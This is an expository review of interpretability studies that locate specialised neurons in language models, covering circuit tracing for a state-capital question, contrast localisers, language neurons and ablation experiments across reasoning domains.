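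### From 257 neurons to 23

For the Texas question, Arora and colleagues switched to the chat version of the model and wrote 50 questions about state capitals. They traced each answer back from the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of those logits. They excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task.

This left 257 of the model's 458,752 neurons for the Dallas question. To interpret them, the researchers used machine-written descriptions from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which covers every neuron in this model. They picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant they chose from the range −4 to 4.

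| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The five effective groups changed the answer in ways that fit their labels. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals, as inhibiting the Dallas features had in Haiku. The groups also match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model, using a different kind of unit. This match is weaker evidence than the steering, because the researchers knew about the earlier diagram when they sorted the neurons.

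Several things could explain why the "state" group didn't change the answer. The model may hardly need the word "state", since "capital" and "Dallas" already point to Austin. Other neurons may have the same effect as these six. Steering might also have reduced Austin's lead over other answers without eliminating it.

The labels describe what the neurons contribute to this question, which isn't always what they usually respond to. For example, one "say Austin" neuron has a description about words ending in "un". Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the model may identify Dallas by a combination of neurons, none of which represents Dallas alone. The first two steps also overlap, because a neuron for places in Texas already carries information about the state.

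Multiplying activations can't switch on an inactive neuron, so this experiment didn't include a test like the California swap. The experiment shows that the Texas neurons affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses them as a middle step. A neuron for places in Texas could promote Austin directly, because Austin is in Texas.

### A neuron that switches between Texas and Austin

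Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079) had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, and its description is about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most of them, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This did not require reversing the neuron's activation or pushing it far beyond its normal level, so the result is less likely to be an artefact than one that needed a factor of −4.

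The researchers treat this as evidence that the model performs the step from state to capital internally. But a neuron can control whether the model names a capital without helping to find the right one. In this invented example, the neuron adds five logits to every capital:

| Answer | Without the neuron | Added by the neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Austin | 7 | 5 | 12 |
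| Sacramento | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Switching the neuron off changes the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". But Austin's five-logit lead over Sacramento comes entirely from other parts of the model, which must already have connected Austin with Texas.

L23/N8079 might instead take part in the lookup. It could write a signal meaning "capital" to the residual stream, which later neurons, such as the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31, could combine with Texas to produce Austin. If so, switching off L23/N8079 should reduce Austin's lead over Sacramento. The experiment can't settle this because it recorded probabilities for only the right capital, its state and the city in the question. Measuring the probabilities of other capitals would help.

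Even if the neuron takes part in the lookup, it can't perform the step alone, because it would need information about Texas from elsewhere. It is necessary for the right answer to most of these questions, but not sufficient.

The task also makes a neuron like this more likely. State capitals are common in training text, so a model may well have neurons for naming them. It is less likely to have a neuron for naming the third letter of a state's capital, although that question needs only one more step. All 50 questions ask for the same kind of fact, so they don't test whether the model handles less familiar combinations in the same way.

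### What the selection leaves out

Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and chose 23 of them (9%) because their descriptions made sense. We therefore can't judge from the clarity of the final diagram how interpretable the other 234 are.

A neuron's description can also omit its role. The researchers traced 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. One in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.999. Its description is about the word "and" before lists, so anyone selecting arithmetic neurons by description would have missed it.

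The 0.5% threshold biases tracing towards small circuits. If 300 neurons each contributed 0.1% of the total, together they would contribute 30%, but none would appear in the circuit. Tracing can find a small set of important neurons, but it can't by itself rule out that many neurons with small contributions supply much of the rest. The grammar test addresses this by measuring what 200 neurons can do alone. The steering experiments don't show whether the 23 neurons, or even all 257, would be enough to answer the Texas question.

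Arora and colleagues' main reservation is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They wanted better descriptions and a principled way to group neurons.

### Grouping the neurons automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the grouping and the descriptions. For each neuron in a circuit, the method measures how much each token of the question contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate answer. Two neurons belong together if they are similar in both respects. If a is the similarity of their inputs and b is the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, their combined similarity is

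s = 2ab / (a + b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0, the simple average would be 0.45, but s is 0. This helps separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. Language models then describe each group and score the descriptions. On groups that people assembled for the Texas circuit, the automated descriptions scored about as well as an expert's on inputs and better on effects.

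The researchers divided the neurons from all the capitals questions into 64 groups, a number they chose themselves, and switched off one group at a time. For the Dallas question, 22 of the 25 groups they list left the probability of "Austin" at 94% or higher. These are the three exceptions and the group whose removal helped "Austin" most:

| Group switched off | Probability of "Austin" | Most likely alternatives |
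|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
| "capital city first token" | 0.2% or less | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | Texas 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | Texas 1.2% |

"Austin" remains the top answer when the "Dallas Texas" group is off, but it loses more than four-fifths of its logit lead over "Oklahoma", which may be the start of "Oklahoma City". When an unimportant group is off, "Oklahoma" has a probability of about 0.6% and "Austin" is roughly 160 times as likely, a lead of about 5 logits. Without "Dallas Texas", "Austin" is only 2.4 times as likely, a lead of 0.9 logits. The remaining lead could come from neurons below the threshold, from attention or from a shortcut like the one in Haiku.

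However, a large effect doesn't establish what a group of neurons does. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that led the same model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off one group of 51 neurons reduced that rate to zero, but the group seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general.

Results for two other questions about state capitals suggest that the Dallas circuit isn't a fixed procedure for all states. When the right answer was Sacramento, switching off the "Los Angeles California" group left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points lower than when an unimportant group was off. When the right answer was Atlanta, "Georgia" seems to have been the model's top answer even with no groups switched off, since switching off unimportant ones left "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at about 34%. Switching off a group called "state name bias"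 made "Atlanta" the top answer.

When "Georgia Savannah" was switched off, "Georgia" rose to 75.8% and "Atlanta" fell to 5.5%. The model evidently still had the state but was much less able to get from there to its capital. If this group had supplied the state, as "Dallas Texas" appears to do, switching it off should have moved the model towards the capitals of other states. Groups with similar labels can therefore contribute to different steps, even when the questions have the same form.

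## Selecting units by what excites them, then switching them off

Arora and colleagues chose neurons for the Dallas question by estimating each one's effect on the answer. Neuroscientists who study people usually have to select brain areas by their activity instead. To find the areas that process language, they use a procedure called a functional localiser, in which they scan volunteers who read sentences and strings of made-up words, and look for areas that respond more to the sentences. Researchers can do the same with a language model, then switch off the units they find and see which abilities the model loses.

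In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared each unit's activations on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, both taken from brain-imaging studies. They ranked units by Welch's t, the difference between a unit's average activations on the two sets divided by the statistical uncertainty in that difference. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units.

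Their units were the entries of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, or 131,072 units in total, so the top 1% is 1,310 units. Each entry adds up the outputs of many neurons and attention heads, so this method can't show whether any single neuron specialises.

### A large effect on language

Zeroing the selected units badly damaged all ten models in the language experiment. Their average score on three sets of language tests fell from 73.3% to 44.8%, but only to 70.9% when random units were zeroed instead. Mistral-7B normally completes "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so with random units zeroed, but produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the selected units were zeroed. In Gemma-2B, zeroing only 46 of 36,864 units cut the score from 69.7% to 45.4%.

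These units are clearly necessary for language, but that doesn't make them specialised. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic. A language model, however, receives every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that without its language units it can't perform any task presented in words. The selected units were less active on equations and computer code than on sentences, but this doesn't show whether the model needs them for equations and code.

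Some of the damage may also be a side effect of zeroing itself. To avoid this problem, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) traced circuits for ten tasks in five models. If a model had a single language network, the circuits for different tasks about linguistic form, such as verb agreement and choosing the right pronoun, should share many connections. The median Jaccard index between two such circuits was 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 between one of them and a circuit for a task like fact recall. The circuits for linguistic form were somewhat better at each other's tasks than at the remaining tasks, so they may have something in common that overlap doesn't capture.

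### Mixed results for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed two localisers for other abilities. For reasoning, they contrasted hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with easy ones, such as 7 + 15. In people, this contrast activates a network that responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes or wants, they contrasted ten stories in which a character has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or written record is out of date.

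Of ten models trained to follow instructions, only three showed specialised units for reasoning and four for theory of mind. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, zeroing the reasoning units lowered the ten models' average score from 37.5% to 34.3%, while zeroing random units lowered it to 35.7%. The difference was clearest in Phi-3.5-Mini, where zeroing the reasoning units lowered the score from 40.3% to 32.1% and zeroing random units raised it slightly. The researchers had expected scores to fall most on the hardest questions, but Phi's fell 14 points on the easiest and fewer than 5 on the hardest. However, its score on the hardest questions started only 7 points above chance, so it had little room to fall.

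The models differed even more on questions about false beliefs:

| Model | Normal | Without theory-of-mind units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |

The results for the first two models fit the idea of specialised units. But in Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units did about seven times as much damage as removing the selected ones. In Phi, removing either set did the same amount of damage. Phi's score on stories without a false belief rose from 86% to 98%, so it may just have started answering with the object's real location.

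### When the bottom units matter more

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the same two localisers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, all with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%. They then tested the language models on three sets of false-belief questions and one set of mathematics questions, and the vision-language models on two sets of questions about images.

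Removing the selected units did not cause a significantly larger loss than the control ablations on any of the six tests. On the mathematics questions, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random ones. The localisers also did not separate the two abilities, because removing the units selected with arithmetic hurt performance on all three false-belief tests more than removing those selected with false-belief stories.

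The bottom units, which the paper describes as the least active, may still be active. A unit that responds equally to hard and easy sums has a t near zero, which puts it in the middle of the ranking. Units at the bottom have a strongly negative t, for example because they are much more active on easy sums. Residual-stream entries can also be negative, so a unit at −8 on hard sums and −1 on easy ones would rank near the bottom despite its strong response to hard sums. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) avoids the problem with negative entries by taking the absolute value of each activation first. Since the bottom units may be active, it is less surprising that they matter for mathematics, but this doesn't support the claim that the top ones are special.

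### Poor contrasts and hidden backups

A poor result could come from the contrast rather than the method. As with attribution, a contrast misses any unit that responds equally to both sides. It would also rank a unit that merely detects three-digit numbers near the top. The mathematics test also included geometry and algebra, which may need other units. Jamaa and colleagues recommend a wider range of material for both localisers and suggest looking inside the layers as well as at their outputs.

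Ten stories of each kind are also very few for ranking so many units. With ten in each set, a unit with no real preference has about a 1% chance of a t above 2.55. Among 131,072 such units, about 1,310 would pass by chance, which is the number the localiser selects. Many units probably have real preferences, but some of those selected are likely to be there by chance. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how much this can matter. They picked the neurons that best distinguished particular concepts, such as Paris. In a representative model, the neurons' selectivity score fell from about 6 to about 2 on new text.

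In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built a much better localiser for theory of mind, with 1,400 items. Some of their pairs use the same story and change only the question. In one, a glitch turns a generous offer of money into an offer of 1 euro, and the question is either what the recipient believes about the offer or how much money he ends up with. For the control ablation, they chose units with a t-value close to zero, which excluded units that responded more strongly to the other condition.

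Across 20 models, removing the selected units hurt theory of mind more than removing the control units. But the difference was small, as removing the control units had about three-quarters as large an effect. Only three of the eight localisers showed this difference when analysed separately. Removing the selected units had a similar effect on an object-tracking task, so some of these units may track who and what is where in a story, which is useful for questions about beliefs but not specific to them.

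Another defence of the localiser is that models can have backup units. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, including three that copy a name into the answer and eight known backups for them. Removing heads one at a time barely distinguishes the backups from the other heads (ROC-AUC 0.60), but doing so once the three main heads are off distinguishes them well (0.94). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work that traced such self-repair partly to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and partly to a few neurons.

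If switching off a localiser's units has only a weak effect, that could equally mean that backup units compensated or that the localiser picked the wrong units. Finding a task-specific loss after removing the units together with their backups would favour the first explanation.

### Separating recall from reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report the kind of separation that Jamaa and colleagues did not find. They compared activity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. Some reasoning questions required the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. About 74% of attention heads and a third of MLP neurons showed either a strong preference for one kind of question or a mixed pattern that was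 stable across subsets of the data.

Switching off the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Switching off the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Switching off the same number of random components lowered each by 2%. This is the right kind of evidence for specialisation, since each set matters for one function and hardly at all for the other. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions. The ablations also combined layers, heads and neurons, so they don't show what the neurons alone contribute.

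A third of all neurons is also a suspiciously large share, and many probably respond to the length or layout of a grammar puzzle. The locations are uncertain too. The paper places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the later ones, but the only layers that consistently responded more to reasoning than to recall were 1, 2 and 18, while layers 19 and 25 responded more to recall.

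### Neurons that prefer a language but aren't needed for it

Languages are easier to tell apart than kinds of reasoning, so they provide a cleaner test of whether activity predicts importance. An earlier method called LAPE looks for neurons that are active much more often on one language than on others. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared it with a method based on relevance, which works backwards from the model's output and divides the credit among neurons. They then selected the neurons whose relevance for a language was concentrated in a small share of its texts. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions when they switched off equally many neurons of each kind:

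| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by relevance | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

The model did slightly better on Vietnamese without the neurons that responded more strongly to it, so those neurons were not needed. The neurons chosen by relevance were necessary for Vietnamese, but removing them also lowered the English score by more than 10 points. The relevance method also failed for Chinese. Removing the neurons it selected for Chinese lowered the Chinese score by less than 2 points, while removing those it selected for English lowered it by almost 7.

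Wu and colleagues found that which language appeared to have its own neurons depended on whether they selected neurons by activity or by estimated effect. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect (activation times gradient), removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by activity in nine models, the Chinese and English neurons were each selective in this way in seven.

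Activity can still help narrow down the candidates. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language neurons selected by both LAPE and its own method were the most effective. It also found that some neurons mark a language with negative activations, which a search for positive activity alone would miss. Han and colleagues select units by attribution instead.

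### Which domains have removable neurons

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for neurons whose removal would delete one domain and spare the rest. They measured each MLP neuron's average activity on a domain as a share of its total over four domains, so 25% means no preference. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those damages everything. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe no such step, so a few highly active units could account for part of the large effect they found on language.

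When the domains were academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons in three models had a share above 60%. Yet a simple linear classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. The subject therefore seems to be represented by a combination of many neurons, though the classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses this information. Removing the 2% of neurons that most preferred a subject lowered scores on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 points more than removing random neurons did, and scores on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern flat, partly because removing the neurons that preferred elementary science lowered scores on every subject. The averages are still compatible with partial specialisation.

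The result was very different when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. About 1% of neurons had a share above 60%. Removing a domain's top 2% of neurons raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.8 to 3.4, depending on the model, and hardly affected the other three. A rise of 3.4 makes the right token about 30 times less likely.

These neurons were also chosen by activity, so activity sometimes picks out necessary neurons. Differences between the tests may partly explain the contrast with LAPE. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where they could help to choose words in those languages. That matters much more for predicting Chinese text than for choosing between A, B, C and D. But the tests can't be the whole explanation, because Le and Li found that LAPE's neurons had little effect on written answers either. The two studies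 also used different models and different formulas for ranking. Researchers have to switch off neurons chosen by activity to find out whether they are necessary.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference between languages and subjects to training. Chinese text and code mostly use their own tokens, so training on them would repeatedly adjust neurons that training on English text does not. Biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them would adjust the same neurons. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from finished models. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models and give one subject its own set of tokens in only one of them.

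Removing the code neurons also lowered accuracy on 150 mathematics word problems, written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English neurons had a large effect on accuracy in only one of the three models.

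## Forty-six tasks in four domains

Neurons chosen by activity separated Spanish from Chinese much better than they separated academic subjects from each other. Han and colleagues instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and found that different kinds of reasoning also depend on largely different neurons. This is the strongest evidence so far for specialised populations, because they compared many tasks in large models and tested the neurons by ablation.

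### The tasks and the models

The study covers four domains, each corresponding to a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. Each task is a set of prompt pairs like the ones below.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a changed detail | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "Some customers know these" or "this" | men, man |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 666 / 18 or 486 / 18 | 37, 27 |
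| Physical reasoning | 9 | a rubber duck or an iron chain in water | floats, sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali praises or shames Wei in front of the class | proud, ashamed |

Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, four are logic, and seven involve computer code or simple procedures such as sorting. The language tasks are mostly about grammar. The physical tasks include judging whether something will dissolve, bounce or fall over. The social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and moral judgments.

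The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. A model got credit for a pair only if it preferred the right answer on both prompts, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if the model succeeded on at least 60% of the pairs. Average success was between 81% and 85% in every domain, so differences in difficulty between domains are unlikely to explain the results.

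For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt, then summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs. They listed the neurons that most favoured the right answer, up to 0.1% of the neurons in the model.

### How much two tasks share

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, about 2.3 million in total, and each task's list contains 0.1% of them, or 2,294 neurons. Across the six models, the lists range from 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. The findings are therefore about populations of neurons and don't show what any single neuron does.

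The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If each list has k neurons, a Jaccard index of J means that the number they share is

shared = 2kJ / (1 + J)

With k = 2,294, two tasks in the same domain share about 524 neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 134.

Two random lists of this size, k, would share k²/N neurons on average, where N is the number of neurons in the model. That is 2.3 neurons, or a Jaccard index of 0.05%. Even the overlap between domains is about 60 times that.

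The true chance baseline is higher, because the neurons that matter for each of the four domains lie mostly in the middle and later layers. If every list came from the same quarter of the layers, chance overlap would be about 0.2%. Chance would produce 134 shared neurons only if both lists came from the same 39,000 or so neurons, less than 2% of the model. Concentration in certain layers is unlikely to explain an overlap this large, so some neurons probably matter for several kinds of task, although the populations are largely distinct.

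Tasks in the same domain also share fewer neurons than the word "module" suggests. The 524 neurons that two tasks share on average are only 23% of each list. They could be a common core that every task in the domain uses, or each pair of tasks could share a different set. The pairwise averages can't distinguish these possibilities, but counting the neurons that appear on every list in a domain would help.

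The separation also depends on how many neurons each list includes:

| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Some of this decline is unavoidable, since longer lists overlap more by chance. But two random lists of 5% of neurons would have a Jaccard index of 2.6%, so chance doesn't explain most of the 10.2%. The neurons with the largest effects seem to be fairly specialised, while different domains share many of the neurons with smaller effects.

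### Using one task's neurons to disrupt another

Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons for one task affect the other tasks. For example, they could run the model on 132 − 129 but set the neurons found with three-number sums to their activations on the altered problem, 130 − 129, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If those neurons also matter for two-number sums, the model may answer 1 instead of 3.

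The researchers did this for all 2,070 combinations of one task's neurons with another task's problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The difference was significant in each of the six models.

| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
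| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks but accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce the average to 19.1 points.

The evidence for a specialised population of neurons is much weaker for social reasoning than for formal reasoning. Disabling neurons from one social task lowered scores on other social tasks more than on the remaining tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Disabling neurons from other domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop caused by disabling neurons from other social tasks. Social tasks also had the lowest neuron overlap with one another, at 8.6%. One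 possible reason is that recognising somebody's boss, inferring a goal and judging an action immoral have little in common apart from involving people. Another is that each social task depends on more neurons, each with a smaller effect.

### Removing information or replacing it

The size of these losses depends heavily on the kind of ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to their average activations and to zero. These are the losses on other tasks in the same domain:

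| Domain | Activations from the altered prompt | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Replacing these neurons' activations with averages or zeros lowered performance in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the pattern of specialisation remains. But the model could still solve most problems without them.

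Activations from the altered prompt do more damage than average activations because they push the model towards the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, 2 from the selected neurons and 1 from the rest of the model. Setting the neurons to an average that contributes equally to both answers leaves the right answer ahead by 1. Setting them to their values on the altered prompt, where they contribute 2 logits towards the wrong answer, puts the right answer behind by 1.

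The neurons therefore strongly influence which of two answers the model chooses, but other tasks in the domain don't depend on them as heavily as one might infer from the 25.9 points. The experiment also left out the effect of a task's neurons on that same task, so it can't show how much each task depends on its own neurons.

### Could the prompts alone produce the four groups?

Han and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the table of overlaps without giving it the tasks' domain labels. Its groups scored 0.78 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the four domains and about 0 for a random grouping. The researchers had set the number of groups to four, so that number did not come from the data.

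Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which could produce these groups without any shared reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the clustering with four measures of prompt similarity. The best, a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scored only 0.39, and simple word counts scored 0.12. Belonging to the same domain also predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure, but the effect size was only 0.14 with the sentence model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. A better measure of meaning might reduce it further.

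GPT-2 small, another control, succeeded on 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, well below chance, because it usually ranked the same answer higher on both prompts. Its difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap had a Cohen's d of 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in every large model. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's d fell to 0.17. GPT-2 represents the meanings of words like "sad" and "heavy" reasonably well, so these meanings alone don't seem to create separate populations for the three kinds of reasoning.

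This control would be more convincing with a larger model that fails the same tasks. GPT-2 small has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons. Two sets of that size that share a single neuron have a Jaccard index of 1.4%, so the overlaps are very noisy.

Neither control fully accounts for differences in the kind of answer. Arithmetic problems end in numbers, while many social problems end in words like "joyful" or "immoral". The researchers measured neurons at the token just before the answer, so some of the neurons may only help to produce a certain kind of word. Results from GPT-2 can't rule this out, because if GPT-2 gives the same answer to both prompts, the neurons that produce its answers probably change little between them and get low attributions.

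Formal reasoning provides partial evidence against this objection, because its answers include numbers, "Yes", "No" and words such as "banana" and "shut". Shared answer words also can't easily explain why mathematics shares more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. Using the same two answers for every task would test this more directly, but every list would then also include neurons for choosing between those two answers.

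### Why attribution found more than activity

Earlier localiser studies found little consistent specialisation for reasoning. One likely reason is that they selected units by activity alone, whereas attribution also accounts for how much the answer depends on a unit.

Han and colleagues also matched their prompts more closely. The two prompts in each pair were similar in difficulty and format and had the same number of tokens, whereas hard and easy sums differ in difficulty and length. Most of the tasks had around 1,000 pairs, compared with ten stories of each kind in the theory-of-mind localiser that Jamaa and colleagues used.

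It isn't clear how much each change contributed. Han and colleagues also studied MLP neurons instead of entries of the residual stream, selected 0.1% of units instead of 1%, and ablated them in a way that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Selecting the same number of neurons by each method, in the same model and with the same prompts, would isolate the effect of attribution.

A localiser that compares hard and easy sums might find neurons that help with difficult problems of any kind. Prompt pairs of equal difficulty would miss these neurons if their activations were the same on both prompts. The study could therefore have missed neurons that support reasoning in general, and its results are better evidence about the neurons that determine which answer is right.

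### Grammar compared with everything else

The evidence for separate language circuits is less consistent. Hanna and colleagues found only partial separation, because their circuits for linguistic form overlapped with one another barely more than they did with circuits for "functional" tasks, such as fact recall.

Han and colleagues found a much larger contrast. Their language tasks overlapped by an average of 9.9% with each other and 1.0% with tasks in other domains. The language tasks overlapped less than Hanna and colleagues' form tasks, so the contrast is larger only because the overlap with other domains is low. The absolute numbers aren't directly comparable, because Hanna and colleagues measured overlap between connections rather than neurons, and the overlap expected by chance depends on how many connections or neurons each circuit includes.

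The choice of tasks probably also affects how many neurons the language tasks share. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks involve agreement, and three of those are variants of choosing between "this man" and "these men". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* supports the idea that agreement tasks have much in common. A wider range of language tasks might have shared fewer neurons.

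Han and colleagues argue that a single "functional" category hides differences between kinds of reasoning. This is a good reason to divide that category, but it doesn't explain why the form circuits in the earlier study had so little in common. The ablation results are easier to reconcile, because both studies found that what matters for one language task tends to matter more for other language tasks than for reasoning.

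Han and colleagues found that language neurons, unlike the others, were common in the early layers. They interpret this as the model processing the language first and then reasoning about it. But the position of the changed word could produce the same result. In "Some customers know these", the changed word is the last token, so neurons at that position can respond to the change from the first layer. In most of the reasoning tasks, the change comes earlier in the prompt, and attention has to carry the information to the last token before neurons there can respond. Reasoning neurons would then appear in later layers even if the model had begun reasoning in early layers at other positions.

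### Longer answers and other domains

All of these measurements concern the choice between two short answers. They don't show whether the same neurons matter when a model writes out a long solution, plans several steps ahead or notices a mistake and goes back.

In one example of a longer answer, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they zeroed the physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with the wrong physics.

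We would expect this if the populations were specialised, but it is one answer from one model. The researchers also had to remove the top 5% of neurons, or about 88,000, to see the effect. In their accuracy tests on the same model, removing that many neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. Populations of this size are much less specialised than the shorter lists of neurons.

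Han and colleagues took the four domains from research on the brain, but they acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. The clustering result partly supports the choice of domains, because the algorithm was not given them. But the researchers chose the tasks to represent those domains, and tasks that fall between two domains would be a harder test.

Understanding what people mean by what they say is one such case, since it involves both language and other people's intentions. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48 models and found a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy on questions about intended meaning and accuracy on theory-of-mind questions. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its accuracy on intended meaning better than its scores on two general language tests did. They treat this as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.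 Similar tasks might make language less distinct from social reasoning in Han and colleagues' data, where language was the most clearly separated domain.

Another approach is to start from the model's units and see what functions they form. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search beyond neurons by grouping a model's internal features into "functional parcels" and then linking them to cognitive abilities.

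The focus on MLP neurons also leaves out attention. Li and Subramani found that whole attention heads and MLP blocks were much less task-specific than neurons. Formal and physical reasoning could therefore use different neurons but the same attention heads to bring together the relevant parts of the prompt. In that case, the MLP neurons would be specialised, but the model's reasoning would be only partly modular.

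### Interference as an explanation

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) predicted that language models would need separate systems, or modules, to use language successfully in real life. It acknowledged that these modules could emerge from training rather than deliberate design, and that a system without modules could in principle behave the same way.

In the brain, specialisation might save energy by keeping most cells inactive during any one task. Training does not penalise a language model for using more neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They suggest it arises because different computations would otherwise interfere with each other.

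Interference can happen while a model processes text. To predict the end of a detective story, for example, a model may need to track both a suspect's motive and the path of a bullet. A neuron has only one activation at each token, so if it responds to both, later layers can't distinguish a change in one from a change in the other from that neuron alone.

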